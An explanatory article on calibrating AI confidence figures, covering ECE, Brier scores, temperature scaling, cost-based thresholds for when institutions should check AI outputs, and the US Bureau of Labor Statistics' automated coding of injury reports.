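# Calibrated AI confidence and how much institutions must still check

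## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea developed in weather forecasting. If a bureau announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, rain should fall on about thirty of them. The same standard applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model that answers questions, reads X-rays or sorts forms, because the model can give a probability that each answer is right. That probability is the model's confidence. Some models compute it from their internal scores, and others write it out in words or numbers.

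An institution that uses a model, such as a hospital or a statistics office, usually has people check the output, which takes up some of the time the model saves. If the model's confidence figures are accurate, staff can check just the doubtful answers and accept the rest. Otherwise, they can't rely on a "95%" next to an answer when deciding whether to check it.

A model is perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1,

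P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, the share that are right is p. If the share is lower, the model is overconfident. The same test works for people. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who predicts a 30% probability of pneumonia for a group of patients and is calibrated if 30% of them have it.

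A single answer cannot be calibrated. If its confidence is 0.7, it is either right, which leaves a gap of 0.3, or wrong, which leaves a gap of 0.7. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that the gap on one case can be zero only when the confidence is 0 or 1. But if ten answers have a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, there is no gap. Calibration is therefore a property of a model on a particular set of cases. The result may differ for another hospital's patients or next year's forms, and a model can be calibrated on the whole set but miscalibrated on groups within it.

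Calibration can be checked from a record of forecasts and outcomes, without settling what the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday was. The statistician Philip Dawid saw this as an advantage in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He also proved that forecasters who update on each day's outcome and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. A forecaster's opinion of its own calibration is therefore no evidence of it, so somebody has to compare the forecasts with outcomes.

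### Ten answers, scored by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions and a checker marks every one.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong (0) | 0.36 |
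| 9 | 0.6 | wrong (0) | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | wrong (0) | 0.36 |

A reliability diagram is the usual way to plot such a record. Each point represents a group of answers with similar confidence (a "bin"), with the group's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. This model's two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), both fall below it, so the model looks overconfident in both bins. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

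Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the picture into a single number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share right − mean confidence|

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean of the squared differences in the last column: 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten rain forecasts in much the same way and arrived at 0.19. (He added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones.)

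### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

If the model had instead given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, they would all fall into one bin. Six of the ten are right, so the bin's confidence and share right would both be 0.6, and the ECE would be zero. The model would be perfectly calibrated on these answers, but its confidence figures wouldn't help a checker decide which ones to open. Dawid similarly remarked that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but not necessarily any good.

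The flat figures lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual values. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The original table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. If every answer has a confidence of 0.6, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

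A checker with time to open only five answers could use the original figures to choose the five at 0.6, and would find three of the four errors. With the flat figures, the same checker would pick five at random and find two errors on average. The overconfidence in the original figures didn't affect which answers the checker opened, because that choice depended only on the order of the figures, but it made the estimate of the remaining errors too low. Five unopened answers at 0.9 should contain half an error on average, and these contain one.

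Accuracy is separate from both calibration and discrimination. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to state their confidence on three sets of test questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78% right and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 72%. Scout nonetheless had the lower calibration error (an ECE of 0.13 against 0.15), and its confidence was very slightly better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.79).

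The meteorologist Allan Murphy found the exact relation between these properties in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). He split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. It is zero for a calibrated model, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each confidence level and the share right overall. It is higher when the model's confidence better separates answers that are right more often from those that are right less often. Uncertainty is the share right overall times the share wrong overall, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

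For the ten answers, reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The sum 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 equals the earlier 0.225. The next table adds corrected figures, with 0.8 replacing 0.9 and 0.4 replacing 0.6.

| Confidence figures | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.225 |
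| Corrected (0.8 and 0.4) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Flat (0.6 throughout) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The Brier score distinguishes the last two rows, which ECE does not, and it gives even the overconfident original a better score than the flat figures. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to calculate the terms from the last column. Reliability is the original score minus the corrected score (0.225 − 0.20), and resolution is the flat score minus the corrected score (0.24 − 0.20).

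Resolution and AUROC are related but different. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the confidence groups, regardless of which group is more accurate, while AUROC also depends on whether the more confident answers are right more often. If the 0.9 answers had been right 40% of the time and the 0.6 answers 80%, resolution would still be 0.04, but the AUROC would fall well below 0.5.

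Reliability is also easier to repair than resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about the verification of weather forecasts, observe that statistical correction after the fact can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. For an institution choosing a model, this difference probably matters more than the headline ECE. With enough marked cases, its own staff can correct confidence figures that are uniformly too high, but such corrections can't make figures informative if they barely vary from one answer to the next.

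### Proper scoring rules, and the trouble with ECE

In 1950, Brier worried that if a score rewarded forecasts that differed from what forecasters believed, they would try to improve their scores instead of predicting the weather. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability.

The Brier score has this property, and the proof is one line. Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports q. The expected score is

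p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first term, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting full certainty gives 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". In a series of 85 rain forecasts that he tabulated, rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

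Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors more heavily than Brier's score does, and engineers commonly train neural networks on it. Jochen Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended Murphy's split from Brier's score to every proper rule.

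Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 0.8 chance of being correct and the other half have a 0.4 chance. The model can report 0.6 for every answer and still have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence no longer distinguishes the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. On small samples, reporting 0.6 throughout can even give a lower ECE than reporting the true chances. With five answers of each kind, the average ECE is about 0.11 for reporting 0.6 throughout and about 0.15 for reporting the true chances, with the latter due entirely to sampling error. Selecting models on ECE alone can therefore favor those with less informative confidence.

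Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its answers at 0.9 confidence and on 70% of an equal number at 0.6. With a separate bin for each confidence level, both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. With one bin for all the answers, the mean confidence and the share right are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can hide miscalibration but never create it. Sampling noise can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, especially with narrow bins, which hold few answers each. By the paper's approximation for small errors, quadrupling the number of bins halves the signal-to-noise ratio of a calibration test.

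The apparent overconfidence in the ten-answer table, with its ECE of 0.15, is not evidence that the model is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence figures would show an ECE of about 0.14 on average from ten answers, because the share correct in a group of five rarely matches a stated confidence of 90% or 60% exactly. With a thousand answers, the same perfect model would show about 0.014. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a perfectly calibrated model scored worse than a mediocre one on little data. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a test of language models, drew repeated samples of 50 to 500 cases from one set of 771 and found that the ECE varied far more from sample to sample when the samples were small.

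So an ECE means little without the number of cases and the number of bins, and it should be reported with a Brier score or an AUROC. The Brier score doesn't require bins, but splitting it into Murphy's three terms does when the confidence figures are all different. Siegert explains that the terms may not then add up exactly to the Brier score.

### Correcting a model after training

If a model's confidence figures are consistently too high, the obvious remedy is to measure the error on cases with known answers and adjust for it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the now-dominant method for doing this to a test of calibration that David Cox published in 1958.

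Platt scaling is the standard starting point in machine learning. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, Platt (1999) worked with a type of classifier that produces scores but not probabilities. He left the trained classifier unchanged and fitted an S-shaped curve to convert its scores to probabilities. For a score z, the corrected probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))), where a and b are fitted to cases with known outcomes.

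A more accurate neural network can be less well calibrated. Tests in 2005 found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The old network misclassified 45% of the test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 5%. The modern one misclassified 28% but had an ECE of 16.5%.

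They offered an explanation based on the logarithmic score but did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence in answers that are already right. That higher confidence carries over to new images, where its answers are right less often. The finding does not hold for every later network. Lane cites later work in which a network's design mattered more than its size, and some recent designs were among the best calibrated.

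The correction that Guo and colleagues recommended is temperature scaling, a version of Platt's method with a single adjustable number. A classifier gives each possible option k a raw score zₖ, and the usual formula turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, T above 1 moves them closer together, and T below 1 moves them apart. If three options have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the top option gets 84% at T = 1 and 63% at T = 2. The engineer picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of marked cases kept out of training. For the 110-layer network, adjusting this one number cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which used a full matrix of about ten thousand adjustable numbers for 100 categories, overfitted the marked cases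 and raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Dividing the scores by a positive number does not change the ranking of a single answer's options. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does too. Mattei and Loureiro proved that no other correction in the same linear family guarantees this.

Temperature scaling can still change how different answers rank by confidence, which determines the order of a checker's queue. Suppose one answer has 0.65 on its top option and the remaining 0.35 spread evenly over seven others, while a second has 0.60 on its top option and 0.40 on a single rival. At T = 2, the first answer's top probability drops to 0.34 and the second's only to 0.55, so the second now ranks higher. This reversal cannot happen if every answer has just two options. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC somewhat, even though it adds no new information about any case.

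The choice of marked cases can also go wrong. If the model happens to make no mistakes on them, the best-fitting T is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. Mattei and Loureiro note that the more likely reason for the lack of mistakes is that the set was too small. One remedy they suggest is to forbid any T below 1, so that the correction can lower a model's confidence but not raise it.

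## When a confidence figure justifies skipping a check

Checking an output makes sense when the check costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose an output has a chance p of being right. A check costs c, an error that nobody catches costs L, and a check catches an error with probability d. If the institution accepts the output unchecked, it loses (1 − p)L on average. If it pays for a check, it spends c and still loses (1 − p)(1 − d)L on average, because the checker misses some errors. Accepting the output unchecked is cheaper when

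(1 − p)L < c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

which simplifies to

(1 − p)dL < c, or p > 1 − c/(dL)

The last expression, 1 − c/(dL), is the review threshold. It rises when errors become more expensive, and falls when checks become more expensive or less effective. If c is greater than dL, the threshold is below zero and no output is worth checking, however doubtful it is.

The p in this rule is the true chance that the output is right, which nobody knows for a single output. The institution has only the model's stated confidence, which it can use in place of p if the model is calibrated. If 98% of the outputs marked 0.98 are right, the average loss from accepting one is 0.02L, and staff can compare the 0.98 directly with the threshold.

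### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a calibrated model fills in 10,000 records and gives three levels of confidence. A check costs $5, a missed error costs $200, and checkers catch every error they look at (d = 1). The threshold is therefore 1 − 5/200 = 0.975.

| Confidence | Outputs | Expected errors | Expected loss if one output goes unchecked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 60 | $2 | accept |
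| 0.95 | 2,500 | 125 | $10 | check |
| 0.70 | 1,500 | 450 | $60 | check |

Checking everything costs $50,000. Checking nothing lets through 635 errors, which cost $127,000. Under the rule, staff make 4,000 checks for $20,000 and miss 60 errors that cost $12,000, for a total of $32,000. The rule therefore costs $18,000 less than checking everything, requires 60% fewer checks, and leaves errors in 0.6% of the records.

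Suppose the top group is actually right only 94% of the time. It then contains 360 errors instead of 60, and the same policy costs $92,000, which is $42,000 more than checking everything. Staff would not discover this through their own work, because they never open those records.

The ECE in this case is only 0.03, since a gap of 0.05 affects 60% of the outputs. A model whose top two groups are accurate but whose 0.70 group is right just 40% of the time has a worse ECE, at 0.045. The policy still costs $32,000 with that model, because staff check the 0.70 group anyway and find the extra errors. The institution needs to know whether miscalibration puts outputs on the wrong side of its threshold, which the ECE doesn't measure. Underconfidence can do this too. If the model marked the top group 0.96 when 99% of it was right, staff would check all 10,000 records and waste the $18,000.

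A calibrated model can also save nothing. If every output carries the average confidence of 0.9365, each unchecked record has an expected loss of $12.70, which is more than the $5 cost of a check. Staff then have to check every record, which again costs $50,000. The saving therefore depends on discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates correct records from incorrect ones. Calibration lets the institution work out the confidence level above which it can skip a check.

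Other information about a record can improve on the model's figure. Say 1,000 of the 6,000 records in the top group are handwritten and 95% of those are right, while 99.8% of the typed ones are. The top group has 60 errors overall, so the 0.99 figure is calibrated. But checking the handwritten records would cost $5,000 and prevent 50 errors worth $10,000, which brings the total cost down to $27,000. An institution that knows about a subgroup like this should work out a separate p for it.

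### Chow's rule and the price of rain

Engineers met this problem in machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to reading worn or badly printed characters. The designer assigns a loss to each possible consequence, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. Alternatively, the designer can fix the share of characters that the machine may reject and minimize the errors among the rest. A rejected character typically goes to a slower procedure, such as a person reading it.

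The general form is now known as Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates it as a rule that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its prediction exceeds the loss from rejecting the case. If rejecting a case has loss c and an error has loss L, the classifier should reject when (1 − p)L > c, which is the skip-or-check rule with d = 1.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. In the example, 60% of the outputs have a confidence of 0.99, so accepting them should leave errors in 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.6% of all the records. A manager can calculate this for any threshold without checking any outputs. But the calculation assumes the probabilities are correct, so it can't reveal that the top group is right only 94% of the time.

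Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces weather forecasters' version of the rule to work by Ångström in 1922. In this "cost-loss model", a user can spend C on protection, such as gritting a road, or risk losing L if ice forms. If the chance of ice is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so the user should act when q is above C/L. The rule for checking AI output is the same, with a wrong output in place of ice and checking in place of gritting.

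Richardson, who worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, showed that C/L is the best threshold when the forecast probabilities are reliable. If they are not, the forecaster can generally relabel them from past results, without knowing anyone's costs, so that users can take each figure at face value. Studies that Richardson cites put C/L at 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The ratio for the 10,000 records is 0.025, which is in the orchard range.

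This is an argument for giving institutions a probability instead of a flag that says "sure" or "unsure". A flag has a built-in threshold, which may not suit any user's costs. Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast for more than a millimeter of rain five days ahead, over the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. The probability forecast was more valuable to every user and helped a much wider range of them.

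*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) measures value on a scale that also works for checking. A policy scores 0 if it costs the same as the best policy for someone who knows only the overall frequency of the event, and 1 if it costs the same as acting with perfect foresight. For the 10,000 records, a score of 0 corresponds to checking everything for $50,000, and a score of 1 to checking only the 635 wrong records for $3,175. The rule costs $32,000, so it saves $18,000 of a possible $46,825 and scores 0.38. With the overconfident top group, the score is about −0.93, and the institution would do better to ignore the confidence figures.

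The same scale gives the Brier score an economic meaning. Murphy proved in 1966 that the average value over users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1 equals the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement in Brier score over always quoting the overall frequency. Real ratios seem to cluster near zero, though, so the average can mislead. In Richardson's example, forecasts of more than 20 millimeters of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06. Yet the users who could benefit most, those with very low ratios, could get about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. An institution with expensive errors should test a model at the institution's own threshold before rejecting or buying it based on its overall score.

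### Better models or better confidence figures

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) builds a theory to answer whether a model still needs good confidence figures as it improves. He starts from the unevenness of current AI, which can answer one question well and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. A buyer usually sees only an average score.

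Gans illustrates the problem with a bridge. The pylons are the things a model knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more over longer spans. The spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. A person walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If the walker's limit is 6 meters, the engineer's average makes the bridge look safe when it isn't. A walker who can see the pylons uses the short spans and avoids the long ones. (On a real bridge that would not get anyone across, but an office can give a model some tasks and keep the others.)

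The gap between 5 and 6.8 meters is also a reason for caution about benchmarks, which may contain a different mix of tasks from the one in the office that buys the model. Gans (2026) states in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a retitled version of the paper, that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark when an organization's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

In the formal model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and it interpolates between them. At distances s and t from the nearest known points on either side, its expected squared error is

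σ² = st/(s + t)

The error, σ², is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap. Using an answer yields 1 − σ²/q, and doing without the AI yields zero. q is high when the stakes are low or answers are easy to verify. Averaged over all tasks, σ² is 1/(3λ), so using the AI for everything yields 1 − 1/R, where R = 3λq. A user who can't see σ² and must decide once for all tasks should adopt the AI only if R is at least 1. A user who sees σ² for each task relies on the AI only where σ² is below q, and gains on average at any R above zero.

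Gans calls the second user "calibrated", but this user needs discrimination as well.

At R = 0.5, blind use loses 1 unit per task on average, so the blind user doesn't use the AI and gains nothing, while the user who sees local reliability gains 0.18. At R = 1, the blind user breaks even and the other gains 0.34. At R = 2, the blind user gains 0.50 and the other 0.55. Doubling the AI's coverage from R = 0.5 to R = 1 therefore adds nothing for the blind user and 0.16 for the other. Doubling it again to R = 2 adds 0.50 for the blind user but only about 0.22 for the other, who was already avoiding the worst tasks. Better models and better calibration are complements below the adoption threshold, where each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes above it.

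The 10,000 records follow the same pattern if the error rate in every group changes by the same factor.

| Errors in each group | Cheapest policy without confidence figures | Cost with the figures | Saving from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | check all, $50,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 |
| As in the example | check all, $50,000 | $32,000 | $18,000 |
| One tenth as many | check none, $12,700 | $11,200 | $1,500 |

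Halving the errors from the first row to the second saves $12,000 for an institution with confidence figures but nothing for one without them, which checks everything in both cases. By the last row, the model is good enough to use unchecked, and the figures add little. But that row assumes an error still costs $200. Institutions may respond to a better model by giving it work with higher stakes, which lowers R again.

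A developer can also repair the worst gaps directly. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-meter span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 meters to 3.6, while adding it in the 2-meter span cuts the average only to 6.6. Gans proves that the benefit grows with the square of the gap. Evening out a model's reliability makes confidence figures less valuable, because users have fewer tasks to avoid that the model does badly.

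These results are theoretical, and they assume the second user sees σ² perfectly without spending anything to learn it. Gans notes that a noisy signal would put the user between the two extremes. The change at R = 1 is abrupt because the model forces the blind user to take everything or nothing. Institutions can run a trial on some of their work, so the change would probably be more gradual for them.

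### When checking is the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They give each task two costs, one for having an AI do it and one for having a person verify the result. Firms automate a task when the AI costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than the most they are willing to spend on it. Tasks that meet both conditions make up a "safe industrial zone". Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into a "runaway risk zone".

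More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for a mistake to show and divided by the expert's experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years. Since computing power doesn't speed up that feedback or supply experienced people, AI can take on more tasks than people can afford to verify, and verification then limits how much of the work is safe to use. Catalini and colleagues expect this limit to tighten, because automation removes the junior work through which people learn to check work expertly.

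Confidence figures relax this limit but don't remove it. In the example, staff who can make 4,000 checks can handle 10,000 records instead of 4,000. If the model produces 100,000 records with the same mix of confidence, staff would need to make 40,000 checks under the rule. They then have to choose among outputs that are all worth checking, a problem discussed in "Auditing the answers that no one reads". Catalini and colleagues likewise conclude that "rationing and sampling is inevitable" once output grows faster than the supply of experts.

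Catalini and colleagues also explain that a firm may skip checks society would want because it counts only the losses it bears itself. Suppose the institution with the 10,000 records pays $20 of each $200 error and its clients absorb the rest. Its threshold drops to 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, so it now accepts the 0.95 group unchecked and checks only the bottom 1,500 records. Its own cost is $11,200, compared with $21,200 under the stricter policy, but the total cost to everyone rises from $32,000 to $44,500. Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this, because the firm's value for L, the loss per error, leaves out its clients' losses. Catalini and colleagues propose strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would make firms count more of the harm and so raise the amount they are willing to spend on verification.

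A firm might instead have a second AI check the records. Suppose it costs five cents per record but makes most of the same mistakes as the first model and catches only 20% of the errors. Checking all 10,000 records costs $500, and the 508 errors that remain cost $101,600. A manager who assumed that the checker caught every error would expect a total bill of $500. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence. Their model assumes a large penalty for shared errors rather than estimating it from data, so it can't be used to measure how bad the problem is for any given pair of systems.

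The argument is weakest where checking is easy and reliable. The paper gives the example of new mathematical proofs, which people can verify without knowing how the AI found them. When c is close to zero and d is close to 1, the threshold is close to 1, so the institution can check everything and the model's stated confidence hardly matters.

### Unknown costs, shared errors and weak checks

Few institutions know the exact cost of a missed error, but often they don't need to. In the example, accepting the top group and checking the other two is the best policy for any L between $100 and $500. Below $100 the middle group isn't worth checking, and above $500 the top group is worth checking too. A rough estimate of L is enough unless it falls near $100 or $500.

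The cost of an error can also differ from one record to the next. If a mistake in one record would cost $1,000, its threshold is 0.995 and staff should check it even at a confidence of 0.99. A queue sorted by confidence alone puts that record behind a trivial one at 0.95. Sorting by expected loss, (1 − p)L, puts them in the right order when checks cost the same and work equally well. Some losses aren't financial. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in L but acknowledge that the calculation requires putting a number on it.

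When errors tend to occur together, the number of errors varies more around its average. The expected number in the top group is still 60, so the rule still gives the lowest average cost. If the errors are independent, there will usually be between 45 and 75. But suppose a software update has a 1% chance of corrupting all 6,000 records and otherwise leaves them all correct. The confidence of 0.99 is still right on average over many such batches, and the expected loss is still $12,000, but the institution now has a 1% chance of losing $1.2 million. This risk may not show up in its past results, since 99 batches in 100 would have no errors.

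*Meteorology 5540*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Utah, warns of the same problem with weather: a small chance of catastrophe may fall below the threshold for action, yet the event could ruin the user. The cost-loss model assumes that users care only about their long-run average expense, which Richardson lists as a limitation and introduces "utility" to relax. An institution that couldn't survive a $1.2 million loss should give it more weight than its dollar value. It could also check a few of the accepted records. If all 6,000 were corrupt, a single $5 check would expose the failure. The rule omits this benefit because it counts only what a check does for the record being checked, not what it reveals about the others.

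The combined loss from several errors may differ from the sum of their separate losses. In a statistical total, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, while errors in the same direction accumulate. Two mistakes in one patient's file could do far more than twice the harm of one. Each output then has no fixed L, so the institution has to estimate the loss for the whole total or the whole file.

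The rule also has the odd effect of reducing checking when checkers catch fewer errors. If they catch only half of the errors, the threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.95 and the middle group is barely worth checking. If they catch 40%, the threshold is 0.9375 and only the bottom group is worth checking. That is the cheapest choice with those checkers, but it costs $98,500 and leaves 455 errors in the records. Raising d from 0.4 to 1 would save $66,500, so an institution in this position should probably improve its checks before it adjusts its threshold.

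Checkers can also change right answers to wrong ones. If they do this to a share f of the right answers they see, checking adds an expected cost of pfL. For a record at 0.95, a checker who catches every error prevents an expected loss of $10. But if f is 3%, the check costs $5 plus an expected $5.70 in new mistakes, so the institution would do better to skip it. Both d and f may also vary with the confidence figure, since people who see a high number may look less carefully (see "How people read a model's confidence"). The institution would then need to measure d and f separately at each level of confidence.

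## Injury reports at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measured how often its staff made mistakes before it let a model do part of their work. Its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses asks employers to describe workplace injuries in their own words. The Bureau turns each description into standard codes so that it can count, for example, how many janitors broke an arm in a fall. Before the 2014 survey, staff at the Bureau and in state agencies chose every code themselves. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) reports that they coded about 300,000 cases a year. The first round of coding took an estimated 25,000 hours, and finding and correcting errors took many more.

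Alexander Measure, an economist at the Bureau, led much of the move to automatic coding. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, shows a typical case:

| Question | Employer's answer | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | sanitation worker | occupation: 37-2011 (janitor) |
| What was the employee doing? | mopping floor in gym | |
| What happened? | slipped on wet floor and fell | event: 422 (fall, slipping) |
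| What part of the body was affected? | fractured right arm | nature: 111 (fracture); part: 420 (arm) |
| What object directly harmed the employee? | wet floor | source: 6620 (floor) |

A sixth code records a secondary source, which most cases don't have.

The lists have about 800 codes for occupation and 1,400 for source. A hand-written rule that assigns the janitor code to any job title containing "janitor" would miss most cases. The 2011 survey had 10,325 cases of injured janitors and cleaners, with more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80% of the cases had neither "janitor" nor "cleaner" in the title. So Measure trained classifiers on cases that staff had already coded.

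### Choosing the threshold

The first classifiers used logistic regression. For each possible code, the model gives a weight to every word or pair of words in the description, adds up the weights and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (Measure, 2013), the job title "assistant mechanic" has three possible codes, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The computer would assign the third code if the threshold were 0.6, but would leave the case to a person if it were 0.8. Support vector machines performed about as well, but Measure chose logistic regression because it produces probabilities directly.

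Measure tested thresholds between 0 and 100% on 1,000 cases that experts had recoded. For each threshold, he used the machine's code if its probability was above the threshold and the original human code otherwise. He then looked for the threshold at which the most codes matched the experts'.

Unlike the skip-or-check rule in the previous section, this rule ignores the cost of staff time. It lets the machine assign a code when the machine is more likely than the staff to be right. Counting staff costs would have lowered the threshold further, since a slightly less accurate machine code can still be worth accepting for the money it saves.

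*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the Bureau built the expert-coded set. The Bureau drew 1,000 random cases from the 2011 survey, hid their codes and had three experts in different regions code each case without consulting each other. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements.

Two experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time, so there were many disagreements to settle. Some descriptions have no single obvious answer. For example, the occupation system has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, but an employer may write "firefighter/paramedic". No model can remove that ambiguity. Removing it would require different questions or codes.

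The expert codes also mattered because the model was trained on codes that staff had assigned in normal production, so its probabilities estimate which code staff would choose. Suppose staff give one kind of job the right code 70% of the time and split the rest among several wrong codes. A well-fitted model would then report 0.70 for a code that is always right. It would look calibrated when measured against production codes but would be underconfident when measured against expert codes. A threshold chosen on production codes could therefore send too many cases to human review.

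A test of 1,000 cases is still small for lists this long, because most of the 1,400 source codes will appear only once or not at all. An accuracy of 75% also has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish between thresholds that perform almost equally well.

### Machine and human accuracy

Measure's 2017 paper compared the Bureau's manual coding of the 1,000 cases with coding by the logistic regression models then in use and by a new neural network. The manual figures include the automated consistency checks and the state and national reviews that followed the first coding, so the models were compared with reviewed codes rather than one person's first attempt.

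| Code | Manual process, % right | Logistic regression, % right | Neural network, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | none | 85.0 |

The neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process, on average over the six tasks, and 24% fewer than logistic regression on the five tasks they shared. It builds each word from its letters, which helps with misspellings, and it accounts for word order. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, writes that the older models struggled with misspellings such as "lansaper" for "landscaper", and with distinctions such as a man falling on a car versus a car falling on a man.

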